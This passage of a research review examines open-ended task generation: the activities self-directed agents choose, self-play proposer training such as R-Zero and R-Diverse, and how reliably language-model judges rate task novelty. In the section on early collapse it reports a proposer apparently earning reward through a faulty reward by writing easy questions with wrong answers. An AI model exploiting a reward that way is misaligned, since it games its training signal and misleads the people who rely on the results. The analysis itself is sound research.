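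If runs had fallen into patterns at random, in the overall proportions, three or more of the six models would have been consistent across their runs only about 3% of the time. So each model probably has a preferred kind of activity, and the preferences differ between models, which is evidence against complete homogenization. The settings may have exaggerated the consistency and the introspection. Most runs used a temperature of 0.2 or lower, which makes repeated runs more alike. The prompt told the agent that it existed in cycles, and its only tools were memory and messages, so its own situation was one of the few things it could investigate.

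Many agents choose no task. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models folders of records from four public services, such as a city's participatory budget and a hospital's staffing plan. The records contained problems that an agent could work on, including reviews awaiting a decision and gaps in the data. In 1,800 runs with open instructions such as "Do what you want", the agents read the records 96.9% of the time but produced a document or a task of their own in only 18.7% of runs. The figure was 16.0% in an empty workspace, so having records to work on made little difference.

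The rate ranged from zero for Gemma-3-12B to 90% for Apertus-8B, although most of Apertus's files were boilerplate. The models that produced most in the empty workspace also tended to produce most among the records, which again suggests stable differences between models. Most of the ten models were small or had been superseded by 2026, and newer ones may take more initiative. Inactivity is also a different problem from narrowing. OMNI-EPIC demands a task in every round, so its proposer can't keep reading indefinitely, but these runs show that much of the apparent initiative comes from that demand.

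These experiments were all short, but *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) kept six agents running for about twelve weeks, with long-term memory, internet access and a limited budget. The agents developed different occupations. One wrote essays, another composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and a third turned simulations of artificial life into animations made of text characters. The essayist and the composer both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the agents' histories may have mattered as well as their models. But the six agents used four different models, and the researchers changed the agents' prompts, tools and budgets during the run, so the cause is unclear.

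Masumori and colleagues measured the differences between agents with a silhouette score, which is high when each agent's outputs are similar to one another and unlike those of the other agents. For the agents' self-directed work, the score started near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and then settled well above its starting level. For their conversations with one another, the score stayed near zero because they all wrote in a similar way.

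The rise is evidence against homogenization, at least for agents that build up separate memories. The score also rises when each agent settles into its own specialty, such as composing, so it doesn't show that any one agent broadened its range.

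## What happens to the tasks when the proposer is trained

A proposer that is only prompted keeps the same tendencies however its tasks turn out. In self-play, the proposer is trained on a reward that depends on the solver's results, which changes the tasks it writes next. This training could correct the pretraining prior, because a familiar kind of task should stop earning reward once the solver has mastered it. It could also narrow the tasks further if a few kinds reliably earn reward and the proposer comes to write little else.

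### A reward for difficulty

Much of the evidence comes from variants of *R-Zero* (2025), which trains a language model on mathematics without human-written problems or answers. The system makes two copies of one pretrained model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn.

In the first phase of each round, the solver stays fixed. The proposer writes a problem, the solver answers it several times, and the system records s, the share of answers that match the most common one. The proposer's reward is min(s, 1 − s). With ten answers, the reward is 0 if all ten agree, because the problem is too easy. It peaks at 0.5 if five agree and drops to 0.2 if only two do. In the second phase, the proposer stays fixed and writes a large set of problems. The system keeps those with a middling s, such as 0.3 to 0.7, and trains the solver to give the most common answer to each.

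The loop raised the average mathematics score of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base by 6.49 points. But the reward is the same whether answers disagree because a problem is hard or because it makes no sense. VentureBeat reported that the accuracy of the solver's majority answers fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third.

Apart from a penalty for repetition, the proposer's reward depends only on difficulty. Under the earlier formula for preference training, q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β), two task families that earn the same reward keep the ratio they had in the prior. For example, if the model was ten times as likely to propose algebra as geometry before training, it still is afterwards.

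A small difference in reward can greatly change how common two families of tasks are relative to each other. Both of the R-Zero studies described below set β, the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model, to 0.01. At the optimum, a family that earns 0.05 more per problem than another has its odds relative to that family multiplied by exp(5), or about 148. With that advantage, a family that started with 5% of the tasks would end up about 15 times as common as one that started with 50%. Real training stops after a few steps, well short of this optimum, and its algorithm rescales the rewards, but it pushes in the same direction. Feedback can thus displace the family that was most common at first, though another family tends to become dominant instead. The original family may also remain the most common if the proposer can write harder versions of it as the solver improves.

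### How one puzzle can fill a batch

R-Zero penalizes repetition within each batch by grouping problems with overlapping wording, as measured by BLEU, and reducing each problem's reward in proportion to its group's share of the batch. With a batch of 16 and a penalty weight of 1, a problem alone in its group loses 1/16, or about 0.06. If all 16 fall into one group, each loses 1, twice the largest possible reward.

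Here are two invented problems that would escape this penalty:

- Some hens and goats share a barn. Together they have 30 heads and 84 legs. Find the number of goats.
- An attendant counts 50 wheels on 20 parked vehicles, all of them bicycles or cars. How many cars is that?

The same procedure solves both problems. It doubles the number of heads or vehicles, subtracts the result from the number of legs or wheels, and halves what remains, which gives 12 goats and 5 cars. But the two problems share only the word "of", so BLEU measures practically no overlap. A proposer could fill the whole batch with such puzzles, about ducks and cows or stools and tables. If each one split the solver's answers evenly, it would earn 0.44, almost the maximum.

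The penalty also ignores earlier batches. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports three versions of one question in its bank of generated problems, about the arrangements of the letters in "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent. Two of the versions share a run of 14 words and score about 0.7 on a standard BLEU calculation, although the paper presents all three as examples of low BLEU overlap. The penalty would probably have grouped those two if they had been in the same batch, but the proposer wrote them in different rounds.

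### An early slide into easy questions

Dineen and colleagues ran 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 for five rounds. A collapse occurred almost entirely between the first and second rounds, but Self-BLEU and the novelty rate did not detect it. The proposer's entropy and a measure of how much a fresh copy of the model could learn from the questions settled just as early.

Their "mean difficulty" curve is easy to misread, because it appears to show how often the solver's answers agree, so a higher value means an easier problem. In that single round, it jumps from 0.50 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the 8B model. They compare these values with 0.7, the upper limit on solver accuracy, and describe a collapse onto trivially easy problems. The problems also fit this reading. R-Zero's prompt asks for competition problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school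 students could solve, but in the fifth round the 8B proposer asked how many batches Sarah must bake to get 60 cookies if each batch fills five trays of 12.

This shift is puzzling because a problem on which 92% of the solver's answers agree earns no reward in their version of R-Zero. By the last round, only 6.4% of the 8B proposer's problems fell in the range that earns a reward. An appendix to their paper suggests an explanation. In one of its examples, John has 50 dollars and buys a 10-dollar ice cream, and the proposer's answer is that he has 50 dollars left. All ten solver answers were 40. According to the appendix, such problems earned the maximum reward because no solver answer matched the proposer's. Under the published formula, they would earn nothing because the solver's answers all agree.

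If the training code worked as the appendix describes, the proposer could earn reward by writing easy questions with wrong answers. That would also explain why the share of the 8B proposer's answers that were correct fell from 81% to 46% in the same round. The collapse would then be partly due to a faulty reward rather than a general effect of feedback. If the code followed the formula, the proposer shifted to easy questions even though the reward discouraged them, and the cause is unclear.

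The later rounds added little variety to the questions. The 8B proposer's first round had a Vendi score of 40.0, and all five rounds pooled together had a score of 42.2. If every round had contributed 40 entirely new types of question, the pooled score would have been 200. No proposer could get close to that figure, because text embeddings rarely represent two mathematics problems as completely unrelated, but a rise of 2.2 over four rounds is still small.

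### Blocking words at random

To keep the proposer's output varied, Dineen and colleagues developed vocabulary dropout, which blocks a random 15% or 25% of all tokens (words or parts of words) in each batch, apart from those needed for formatting. The blocked tokens change with every batch, so the proposer can't rely on fixed phrasing. When 25% of tokens are blocked, a template that needs ten particular tokens is fully available in only about 6% of batches (0.75¹⁰).

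The mask applied only to the proposer, both during its training and when it wrote problems for the solver. The table shows the solver's average score on six mathematics tests after five rounds, over three runs per setting.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| Self-play, no mask | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| Self-play, 15% of tokens blocked | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| Self-play, 25% of tokens blocked | 36.5 | 43.8 |

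At 8B, ordinary self-play barely improved on the untrained model, while the stronger mask added 4.9 points. This supports the view that the proposer's narrow range had been limiting the solver's improvement. However, 83% of the gain over ordinary self-play came from three of the six tests, which together have only 100 problems.

At 4B, the solver did worse with the stronger mask than with no mask, though the differences between the 4B scores are small enough to be noise. Dineen and colleagues suggest that a small model lacks the capacity to write well with so many tokens missing. Their counts of usable problems, meaning those that were suitably difficult and had a correct answer, fit this explanation. At 8B, the mask doubled the number of usable problems, from 163 to 325. At 4B, the number went from 275 to 269, so the extra variety did not produce more usable problems.

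Masking also didn't help when an 8B proposer wrote problems for a 4B solver. The solver averaged 38.8 without a mask and 37.4 with one. The researchers think the two models' difficulty levels were already mismatched and the mask made this worse. This experiment used the weaker mask, and only while the proposer wrote problems, so it isn't directly comparable to the 8B success. A drop on one 40-problem test also accounts for the entire difference.

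A separate experiment gives better evidence that the problems themselves had improved. Dineen and colleagues took the last round's problems from the 8B runs, kept those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a fresh 4B model on each set. The model scored 41.3 after training on the masked proposer's problems and 38.2 after training on the ordinary proposer's. Wrong answers and the live interaction between proposer and solver can't explain this gap.

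It is less clear that the mask stopped the proposer from recycling tasks. With 25% of tokens blocked, the 8B proposer's pooled Vendi score rose from 51.1 after one round to 57.2 after five. About three-quarters of its final lead over the ordinary run was already present after the first round, and at 4B over nine-tenths was. Blocking words changes the wording immediately, and embeddings depend partly on wording. The mask clearly increased variety, but later rounds still mostly produced tasks similar to earlier ones.

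Variety may not explain the whole gain in scores either. The researchers also tried two existing methods that limit training on the tokens that most reduce a model's entropy. Both raised the 8B solver's score to about 41.5, a gain roughly half as large as the mask's, but barely changed the length and general makeup of the questions.

### Comparing problems by their solutions

Li and colleagues changed the reward instead of the vocabulary. They first found that in an ordinary R-Zero run, the repetition penalty kept falling, which would suggest that the problems were becoming more varied, but repetition rose within and between rounds.

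Detecting this repetition requires a measure that ignores wording. A language model trained for programming turns each problem into a short Python function that would solve it. The function takes the problem's numbers as inputs and uses neutral variable names, so the problems about goats and cars both become the pair of equations x + y = n₁ and 2x + 4y = n₂. A second model converts the code into an embedding, and problems with similar embeddings count as similar. The penalty within each batch uses this comparison instead of BLEU.

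They also added a memory of the problems from earlier rounds. For each new problem, the system finds its highest similarity to any stored problem, M, and its average similarity to all of them, A. The extra penalty is

½ · max(0, M − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, A − 0.25).

The first part discourages copies of a single old problem, and the second discourages problems that match no single predecessor but still fall in a well-covered area. Suppose a problem splits the solver's answers evenly, which earns a reward of 0.5, but closely resembles earlier work, with M at 0.9 and A at 0.45. Its penalty is 0.3, which leaves 0.2 before any batch penalty. A less familiar problem, with M at 0.6 and A at 0.3, loses only 0.075. If 70% of the solver's answers agree on it, its reward drops from 0.3 to 0.225. It still scores higher than the first problem, which is better calibrated and would score higher under R-Zero's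 own rules.

In addition, 30% of the solver's training problems came from earlier rounds, so that it wouldn't forget old skills. The table gives averages over seven mathematics tests.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| R-Zero, three rounds | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| R-Zero, five rounds | 42.9 | 53.1 |
| R-Diverse, three rounds | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| R-Diverse, five rounds | 52.6 | 56.5 |

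After three rounds, R-Diverse leads R-Zero by only 1.6 points at 4B and 0.7 at 8B. The gap widens later, as R-Zero's scores fall and R-Diverse's keep rising. This would be expected if the harm from repetition builds up gradually.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the system at the 4B model size. Without the memory penalty and the old training problems, the score fell from 52.6 to 49.6. Without the comparison of solution code, it fell to 50.5. Removing only the old training problems lowered the score by 1.4 points, so part of the benefit came from reminding the solver of what it had learned rather than from more varied proposals. With either main component alone, the system still scored far above R-Zero's 42.9 after five rounds. Curbing repetition therefore seems to matter more than how it is measured, though Li and colleagues report no variation between runs for these ablations.

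Ordinary self-play also did different amounts of damage in the two R-Zero replications. After five rounds, Li and colleagues' 4B model had lost nearly all of its gain over the untrained model, while Dineen and colleagues' was still 8.2 points ahead. At 8B, Li and colleagues' model kept a gain of 3.9 points, and Dineen and colleagues' kept only 0.5. The groups used different tests and training settings, and Dineen and colleagues rewarded the solver for matching the proposer's answer instead of the majority answer. Such details evidently affect whether scores collapse when variety does.

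The evidence on repetition is more reliable for comparing the systems than as absolute figures. R-Diverse is trained to reduce similarity between solution codes, so it is expected to do well on that measure. As a further check, GPT-4o compared each new problem with its three nearest predecessors. The share it labeled duplicates rose from 71% to 84% in R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% in R-Diverse. These percentages are probably too high, because GPT-4o was prompted to lean toward "duplicate" when in doubt and to count two problems as duplicates if they need the same core technique.

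The rise for R-Zero is partly automatic, because as the memory grows, new problems will have closer matches in it even if the proposer doesn't change. R-Diverse's decline is therefore more impressive than it looks, since its memory was growing too.

Comparing solutions can also miss differences between problems. A short program that tests one number after another can solve many problems that ask for the smallest number with some property, although a person would need a different idea for each. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work in fields that are hard to express as code.

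### Signs that feedback broadens the tasks

Two other self-play studies reached more favorable conclusions about training the proposer. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave a 3-billion-parameter model only a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic, and had it both propose problems and solve them. The proposer received a reward of 1 if some but not all of the solver's answers to a problem matched, and 0 if they were all the same or all different.

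The proposer's arithmetic problems became more complex. It started with 563 + 247 − 189, and after 20 steps it proposed 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which introduces division, multiplication and powers. Its programming tasks went from squaring every number in a list to finding the longest stretch of a list that contains no repeats. These changes count as broadening within the topic because they involve new procedures, although the researchers chose the examples themselves.

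Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues also compared the arithmetic problems a model wrote during training with 6,400 that the same model had written in advance, using a simplified map of their embeddings. The problems written during training were much more spread out. They suggest that a model struggles to follow an instruction to be "diverse" and benefits from the solver's concrete feedback on difficulty.

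But besides feedback, the two sets also differed in how many problems the proposer wrote per request, which was one during training and 16 for the advance set. A model writing 16 problems in a row may continue the pattern of the first few. It would be fairer to compare against an untrained proposer that also writes one problem at a time. The researchers ran such a proposer and reported the solver's accuracy, but not the variety of the problems.

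| Test | Before training | Proposer never updated | Proposer updated every five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 93.4% | 94.8% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 56.3% | 60.0% |
| Programming | 32.0% | 34.3% | 39.1% |

The untrained proposer produced 91% of the gain in multiplication, 77% in linear equations and 32% in programming. Feedback to the proposer therefore added little in the two simpler topics and perhaps more in programming, where there are more kinds of problem to explore. With only three runs per setting, even the programming difference is uncertain.

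The second study examined *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which a single model writes and solves coding tasks. In each task, the model predicts a program's output, finds an input that would produce a given output, or writes a program that fits some examples. Running the code supplies the correct answer, so the system needs no majority vote. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's average success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds.

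*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) measured the model's entropy, or average uncertainty about the next token, during this training. It was consistently higher when the model was proposing tasks than when it was solving them. Some difference is expected, because there are far more acceptable ways to continue a new task than a correct solution. Higher entropy than the solver's therefore doesn't show that the proposer kept its original range of tasks.

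Other results from the same study suggest that it didn't. Overall entropy fell during training, and in the 3B model it stayed higher when the researchers stopped updating the proposer. They think this is because training both roles puts twice the pressure on the shared model. Token entropy is also a poor measure of how many families of tasks a proposer produces. For example, a proposer that writes only sums of random three-digit numbers has high entropy at every digit but produces a single family of tasks.

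Chae and colleagues also argue that this kind of training can't take a model beyond its starting point, because it only raises or lowers the probability of outputs that the model already produces. An output with a probability of zero stays at zero. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, but in practice training can't reward a task that the proposer never writes. Feedback therefore can't make a family of tasks more common if the prior makes it too rare to be sampled, even if its tasks would earn a high reward.

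### Difficulty changes more readily than kind

These findings conflict less than they appear to. The favorable results compare a trained proposer with a batch of problems written in advance, or with a solver, while the unfavorable ones mostly follow a proposer from round to round. A proposer can write more varied problems than it would in lists of 16 and still repeat itself more with every round.

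Feedback also seems to change the difficulty of tasks more readily than their type. To check whether R-Diverse kept its problems at the right difficulty, Li and colleagues tested every round's solver on samples of 200 problems from each round. The problems became harder, with the untrained model solving 47.5% of the first round's problems and 39.0% of the fifth's. The solver that each round's proposer had trained against always solved close to half. Chae and colleagues also found that Absolute Zero's tasks grew harder during training. Yet repetition rose in R-Zero until Li and colleagues added a measure of problem type to the reward.

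The shape of the reward is unlikely to be the main cause of the narrowing, at least in Absolute Zero. When Chae and colleagues gave that system a reward that peaks at a 50% success rate, its entropy barely changed and its accuracy fell by 2%. The reward could still matter in R-Zero, where it is highest at exactly 50% agreement. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues' proposer received the same reward for a wide range of difficulty, so it had less incentive to settle on one template.

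The proposer's prompt may matter more. R-Zero's proposer receives the same short request every time and never sees its earlier problems. The proposers in Absolute Zero and OMNI-EPIC see a sample of past tasks, so they can make new tasks different from those. None of these studies varied only whether the proposer sees past tasks.

Some of the concentration would probably occur under any reward. Dineen and colleagues trained a 4B model to solve a fixed set of school problems, with no proposer, and its entropy still fell from 0.59 to 0.10. Reinforcement learning favors whatever has just worked, so a trained proposer favors the problems that succeeded in the last round.

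Researchers would have to compare problems from the trained and untrained proposers to find out whether feedback corrects or narrows the prior. They would need to use the same prompt for both, request one problem at a time, and sort the problems by the procedures they require. R-Zero's first measured round doesn't provide this baseline because its proposer had already been through one phase of training. The untrained model may have been just as repetitive, in which case training only failed to improve it.

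Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models might write more varied problems, or they might find loopholes in the reward sooner. Outside these fields, the feedback may be weaker. Yu and colleagues warn that without a clear measure of success, a proposer may swing between trivial tasks and ones that are too hard to teach anything. Simulated robot tasks have such a measure, but it takes much more computation. R-Zero can score a problem from ten short answers, whereas OMNI-EPIC has to train a robot on each task to determine whether it was too hard. With the same amount of computation, a proposer of robot tasks would receive far fewer rewards, so its prior would probably keep more of its influence.

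## Whether language-model judges can tell a new task from a familiar one

If a proposer keeps writing the same kinds of task, a judge can later reject the repeats, as the novelty judges in OMNI and OMNI-EPIC are meant to do. The proposer's narrowness would then matter less, because the agent would train mainly on the few new tasks the proposer wrote. How well this works depends on how often the judge accepts new tasks and how often it accepts repeats.

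Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposals are new, and that the judge accepts 90% of the new tasks and 40% of the familiar ones. It then accepts 90 new tasks and 360 familiar ones. This doubles the share of new tasks from 10% to 20%, but the agent still spends four-fifths of its training on familiar ones.

This judge multiplies the ratio of new to familiar tasks by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, whatever the proposer writes. If the proposer narrows until only 1% of its tasks are new, 2.2% of the accepted tasks will be new. The table shows how three faults affect the original example.

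| Judge | New tasks accepted | Familiar tasks accepted | New tasks among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely admits familiar tasks | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Often admits familiar tasks | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Also undervalues new tasks | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| Inconsistent, with three attempts per task | 99.9% | 78% | 12% |

The last row assumes that the proposer submits every task three times in different words and that the judge decides independently each time, with the rates in the second row. A familiar task then has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of being accepted at least once. Inconsistency therefore helps a proposer that repeats itself, even if the judge's average accuracy stays the same.

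### What research ideas can show about tasks

Much of the measured evidence concerns research ideas, because reviewers have written verdicts on thousands of them. Judging whether a research idea is new is similar to judging whether a task is new. In both cases, a model reads a short description, compares it with earlier work, and decides whether the difference matters.

A judge of tasks has two advantages over a judge of research ideas. The system has its entire archive of tasks, whereas the scientific literature is too large for any judge to search completely. The system can also run the agent on a proposed task to see whether it already succeeds, while no experiment can show whether an idea is new. But whether a task is new depends on the agent's skills, which the judge may not know. OMNI's judge, for example, dismissed "gather wood" as a repeat, although the agent had to learn that phrase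 separately. The percentages below therefore don't apply to tasks, but judges of tasks could make the same kinds of mistake.

### Small variations that judges take for new questions

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) presents RQ-Bench, a set of 1,434 research questions reconstructed from 746 recent computer-science papers. Language models identified the cited works that influenced each paper, the gaps the paper describes in them, and the questions it addresses. Six models received the same cited works and wrote five questions each. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored all the questions for originality, non-obviousness, and how well they addressed a gap.

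In 50 cases, two experts judged whether the human question or the best of five questions from GPT-5.5 was less obvious, without knowing the source of either.

| | Preferred the human question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Second expert | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The scoring rules exaggerate the judges' preference. GPT-5.5 won if any of its five questions outscored the single human one, so a judge that ranked six equally good questions at random would favor GPT-5.5 83% of the time. The experts' preference is harder to dismiss, because the model's question they judged was the best of its five. But the second expert's choices, 28 to 19, could easily be chance. The two experts agreed on 60% of the cases, compared with about 49% expected from their overall preferences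 alone. The comparison is therefore better evidence that experts and judges have opposite overall preferences than that either group can reliably rank a particular pair.

In their comments, the experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions seemed narrow, like small changes to one of the background papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues called a question source-bound if it stayed too close to a single paper, dataset, metric or experiment. They then had the judges score this property directly, from 0 for a broad question to 3 for a very source-bound one.

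This time the judges favored the human questions, which averaged 0.47, compared with 1.17 for GPT-5.5. Only the broadest of the model's five questions counted, which helped the model, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still rated that question more source-bound than the human one in 61% of cases and less so in 7%. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 48% and 15%. The judges could evidently recognize a narrow question when prompted to look for one, but they didn't count narrowness against a question when judging its novelty.

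Language-model judges may even have rewarded narrowness. When Sinhahajari and colleagues removed restrictive instructions from the question-writing prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions became as broad as the human-written ones by the model's own scoring, but the average originality score it gave them fell from 2.39 to 1.90 out of 3. A task loop that relied on such a score would favor small variations over broader changes. It is unclear whether experts would have preferred the broader questions, because they never compared the two sets.

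The experimenters also argue that the questions experts find non-obvious tend to be the broader ones. The first expert's choices matched the two judges' verdicts on breadth in 72% and 76% of cases. But the expert and both judges usually chose the human question, so their choices would have matched in 66% and 71% of cases by chance. The second expert's choices matched the judges' verdicts no more often than expected by chance.

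### Why similarity scores missed the narrow questions

If a narrow question stays close to its source, a simpler test would be to compare their embeddings. Sinhahajari and colleagues tried this with two embedding models, and both rated the human questions as closer to a single background paper than the language models' questions, the opposite of what the test should show if the language models' questions are narrower. The human questions had an average similarity of 0.61 with the first embedding model and 0.54 with the second, while the language models' averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.60 and from 0.40 to 0.48.

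Embeddings mostly reflect a text's topic, and a question can depend entirely on one paper while mentioning many things the paper doesn't. Suppose a paper describes a robot that crosses gaps. Asking whether it still succeeds on a wet platform with a slower camera introduces water, friction and frame rates, which could move the question's embedding away from the paper's. A question about how a robot can tell which gaps it can cross raises a larger problem, even though it uses the paper's own vocabulary.

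The way the benchmark was made may also have contributed. A language model wrote the human questions from descriptions of the gaps in the same background papers, so some of the questions' wording probably came from those papers.

The failure matters for task archives because many systems use embeddings to find the earlier tasks most similar to a proposal. If a proposal is a minor variation on an earlier task but adds enough new objects, the search may not retrieve that task, and the judge will be unable to compare the two.

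### Judges that reject most weak ideas

Other evidence is more favorable. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) uses three groups of machine-learning ideas. The first contains 154 ideas from accepted, highly rated conference submissions whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. The second contains 145 ideas from rejected, poorly rated submissions whose originality most reviewers had disputed and none had praised. The third contains 154 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given only the name of a research area and told to generate a novel idea.

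Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that the generated ideas were not novel by the standards of a leading conference. As a check, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs of human and generated ideas without knowing their origin. The professor preferred the human idea in every pair, including 25 that the strongest judge had got wrong, and considered none of the generated ideas novel.

Six models then judged each idea separately as novel or not. The main measure was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two categories. A category's F1 score is high only if the judge finds most of the ideas that belong in it and rarely includes others. On the set with generated ideas, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.9 out of 100 with the standard prompt, while the other five judges scored between 64.5 and 78.4. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.5 when the prompt gave no definition of novelty.

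The published scores imply an acceptance rate for each judge on each group of ideas. The table also includes two novelty judges from earlier research, both more elaborate than the others. One, the search agent, queries a database of papers repeatedly before deciding. The other, the literature checker, retrieves papers, ranks them, and compares the idea with the ten most relevant.

| Judge | Novel human ideas accepted | Generated ideas accepted | Weak human ideas accepted |
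|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompt only | 81% | 3% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, search agent | 90% | 35% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, literature checker | 90% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4, prompt only | 45% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4, search agent | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4, literature checker | 92% | 76% | 78% |

In the invented example, 10% of proposals are new. Claude Opus 4.6 with only a prompt would raise that share to 77% if the familiar tasks were as easy to reject as these generated ideas, which would counteract a good deal of narrowing. The share would rise to just under 30% if the familiar tasks were as hard to reject as the weak human ideas.

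Both sets are easier to judge than the proposals in a task loop, because they contain only excellent and poor ideas. An archive judge mostly has to make closer decisions, such as whether a second bridge with moving segments requires a new skill. The result still shows that language-model judges don't inevitably admit familiar proposals. How often they do depends heavily on the model and the program around it. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, the share of generated ideas accepted ranged from 0% to 76%.

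### A preference for the middle of the scale

Language-model judges show a different weakness when they rate novelty on a five-point scale. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduced RINoBench, which contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2022 and 2023. Reviewers had scored each paper's novelty, and Schopf and Färber kept only papers whose scores nearly agreed. They averaged each paper's scores and sorted the results into five categories, from "not novel" to "highly innovative and novel". Seven models then judged 277 of the ideas. For each idea, they received the titles and abstracts of related papers, about 25 on average.

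No model identified any of the 15 "not novel" ideas. Only two models identified any of the 34 ideas in the top category, and they rarely did. Nearly all the verdicts were "somewhat novel" or "novel", the third and fourth categories.

GPT-5 had the best macro-F1, at 17.2, but randomly shuffling the human scores among the ideas would give an average of 20. Always answering "somewhat novel" would give an average error of 0.86 categories against the human scores, which is also better than the models' errors of 0.93 to 1.04. The models may still have picked up on signs of novelty that their scores didn't reflect, since their written reasons included most of the arguments that Schopf and Färber had compiled from the reviews, including those about what already existed.

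The two tests define "not novel" differently, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Claude Opus 4.6's success at rejecting generated ideas. In Sternlicht and colleagues' test, an idea could contain something new and still count as "not novel" if it fell short of a leading conference's standard. In RINoBench, "not novel" means that every part of the idea already exists. The reviewers never used that definition, because Schopf and Färber wrote the five descriptions later and attached them to the averaged scores. A low average may therefore mean that reviewers found an idea unimportant rather than entirely familiar. The test also has only 15 ideas labeled "not novel", so the complete failure on them is stronger evidence about this scale than about familiar proposals in general.

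Newer models also show this bias. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) tested six, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found the same concentration in the middle. Five of the six scored zero on both the lowest and the highest category. Gemini 3 Pro is the listed exception, but its published average doesn't match its scores for the five categories, so its row probably contains an error.

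They also tried to correct the bias. Their method interrupts a model after it has reasoned about an idea and reads its hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far. A simple classifier, trained on ideas with human scores, predicts the idea's category from those numbers. The system then inserts a description of that category into the text, and the model finishes its answer accordingly.

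Across nine open models, this raised macro-F1 by an average of 22.3% over each model's best alternative method. The highest macro-F1 was 25.2, compared with 20 for scores assigned at random. Most of the models now recognized some ideas in the lowest category, but the three Qwen3 models still recognized none.

Schopf and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models hold more accurate beliefs than they express. The classifier averaged 20.0 using the hidden state at the first step of reasoning and 22.3 using the one at the last, which suggests that those beliefs are weak. The method therefore spreads the verdicts more evenly but leaves most of them wrong. To use it, developers of a task loop would also need access to the model's internals and tasks that people had already scored.

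Judges' preference for middle ratings could cause two problems in a task loop. If the system accepts anything rated "somewhat novel" or better, familiar tasks will get through. If it ranks proposals and trains on the best, a highly unusual task will have little advantage over an ordinary one. RINoBench supports the first concern more strongly, since its models rarely rated an idea as only marginally novel. Its top category is weaker evidence about very unfamiliar tasks because it contains only ideas that reviewers had already recognized as novel.

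GPT-5.4 rejected more than half of the 154 novel ideas in Sternlicht and colleagues' collection, which shows that some judges are too strict with good new ideas, at least at the standard set by that prompt. But this result doesn't show that they are strictest with the most unfamiliar ideas either, because nobody sorted the ideas by how unusual they were.

### The same pair, a different verdict

Inconsistency is the best established of the three faults, because researchers can detect it without knowing which ideas are new. If a judge's preference between two ideas changes with the prompt, at least one of its judgments is wrong.

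Sternlicht and colleagues tested this by showing judges pairs of ideas from the same research area, one human and one generated. Each judge saw every pair six times, three times in each order, and its verdict was the idea it chose more often. In one prompt, the researchers told the judge that reviewers at a top AI conference had judged one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one. GPT-5.4 chose the human idea in 93.5% of pairs. When they left out the reviewers and asked only which idea was novel, it chose the human idea in 40.9% of pairs. Its verdict changed between the two prompts on 55.8% of pairs.

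The first prompt could be read as asking the model to predict reviewers' opinions, which is a slightly different task. But a smaller change to the wording also had a large effect. When the prompt still mentioned the reviewers but asked which idea they had judged "more novel", GPT-5.4's score fell from 94.8% to 62.7%, with ties counted as half correct.

Testing a judge on human work would not have revealed the problem. When humans wrote both ideas in a pair, removing the reviewers from the prompt lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by about 21. But GPT-5.4 was the less stable of the two on pairs that included a generated idea. This matters for a task loop because a model writes nearly all the proposals.

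In the closest comparison to such a loop, Sternlicht and colleagues paired ideas from a stronger and a weaker model in the same family, with no human ideas, and changed only the judge's prompt. This changed between 13% and 56.5% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred Claude Opus 4.5's ideas to its own in 38% of pairs under one prompt and 67% under another, so the choice of prompt could determine which model researchers judged to be the better proposer.

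Repeating the same question doesn't fix this. When Sternlicht and colleagues judged single ideas once instead of taking a majority of three calls, most scores changed by less than 3 points. Most of the judges' errors must therefore be stable under a given prompt, and voting won't remove them. A loop that keeps one prompt might look consistent, but its designers can't tell whether another reasonable wording would have produced a different archive.

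The wording of the idea can matter too. Rewriting every idea as a short plan, with separate parts for its purpose and method, left Claude Opus 4.6's score for single ideas unchanged but lowered GPT-5.4's by 8.2 points on the set with generated ideas. If task judges behave similarly, some could accept a reworded version of a task they had just rejected.

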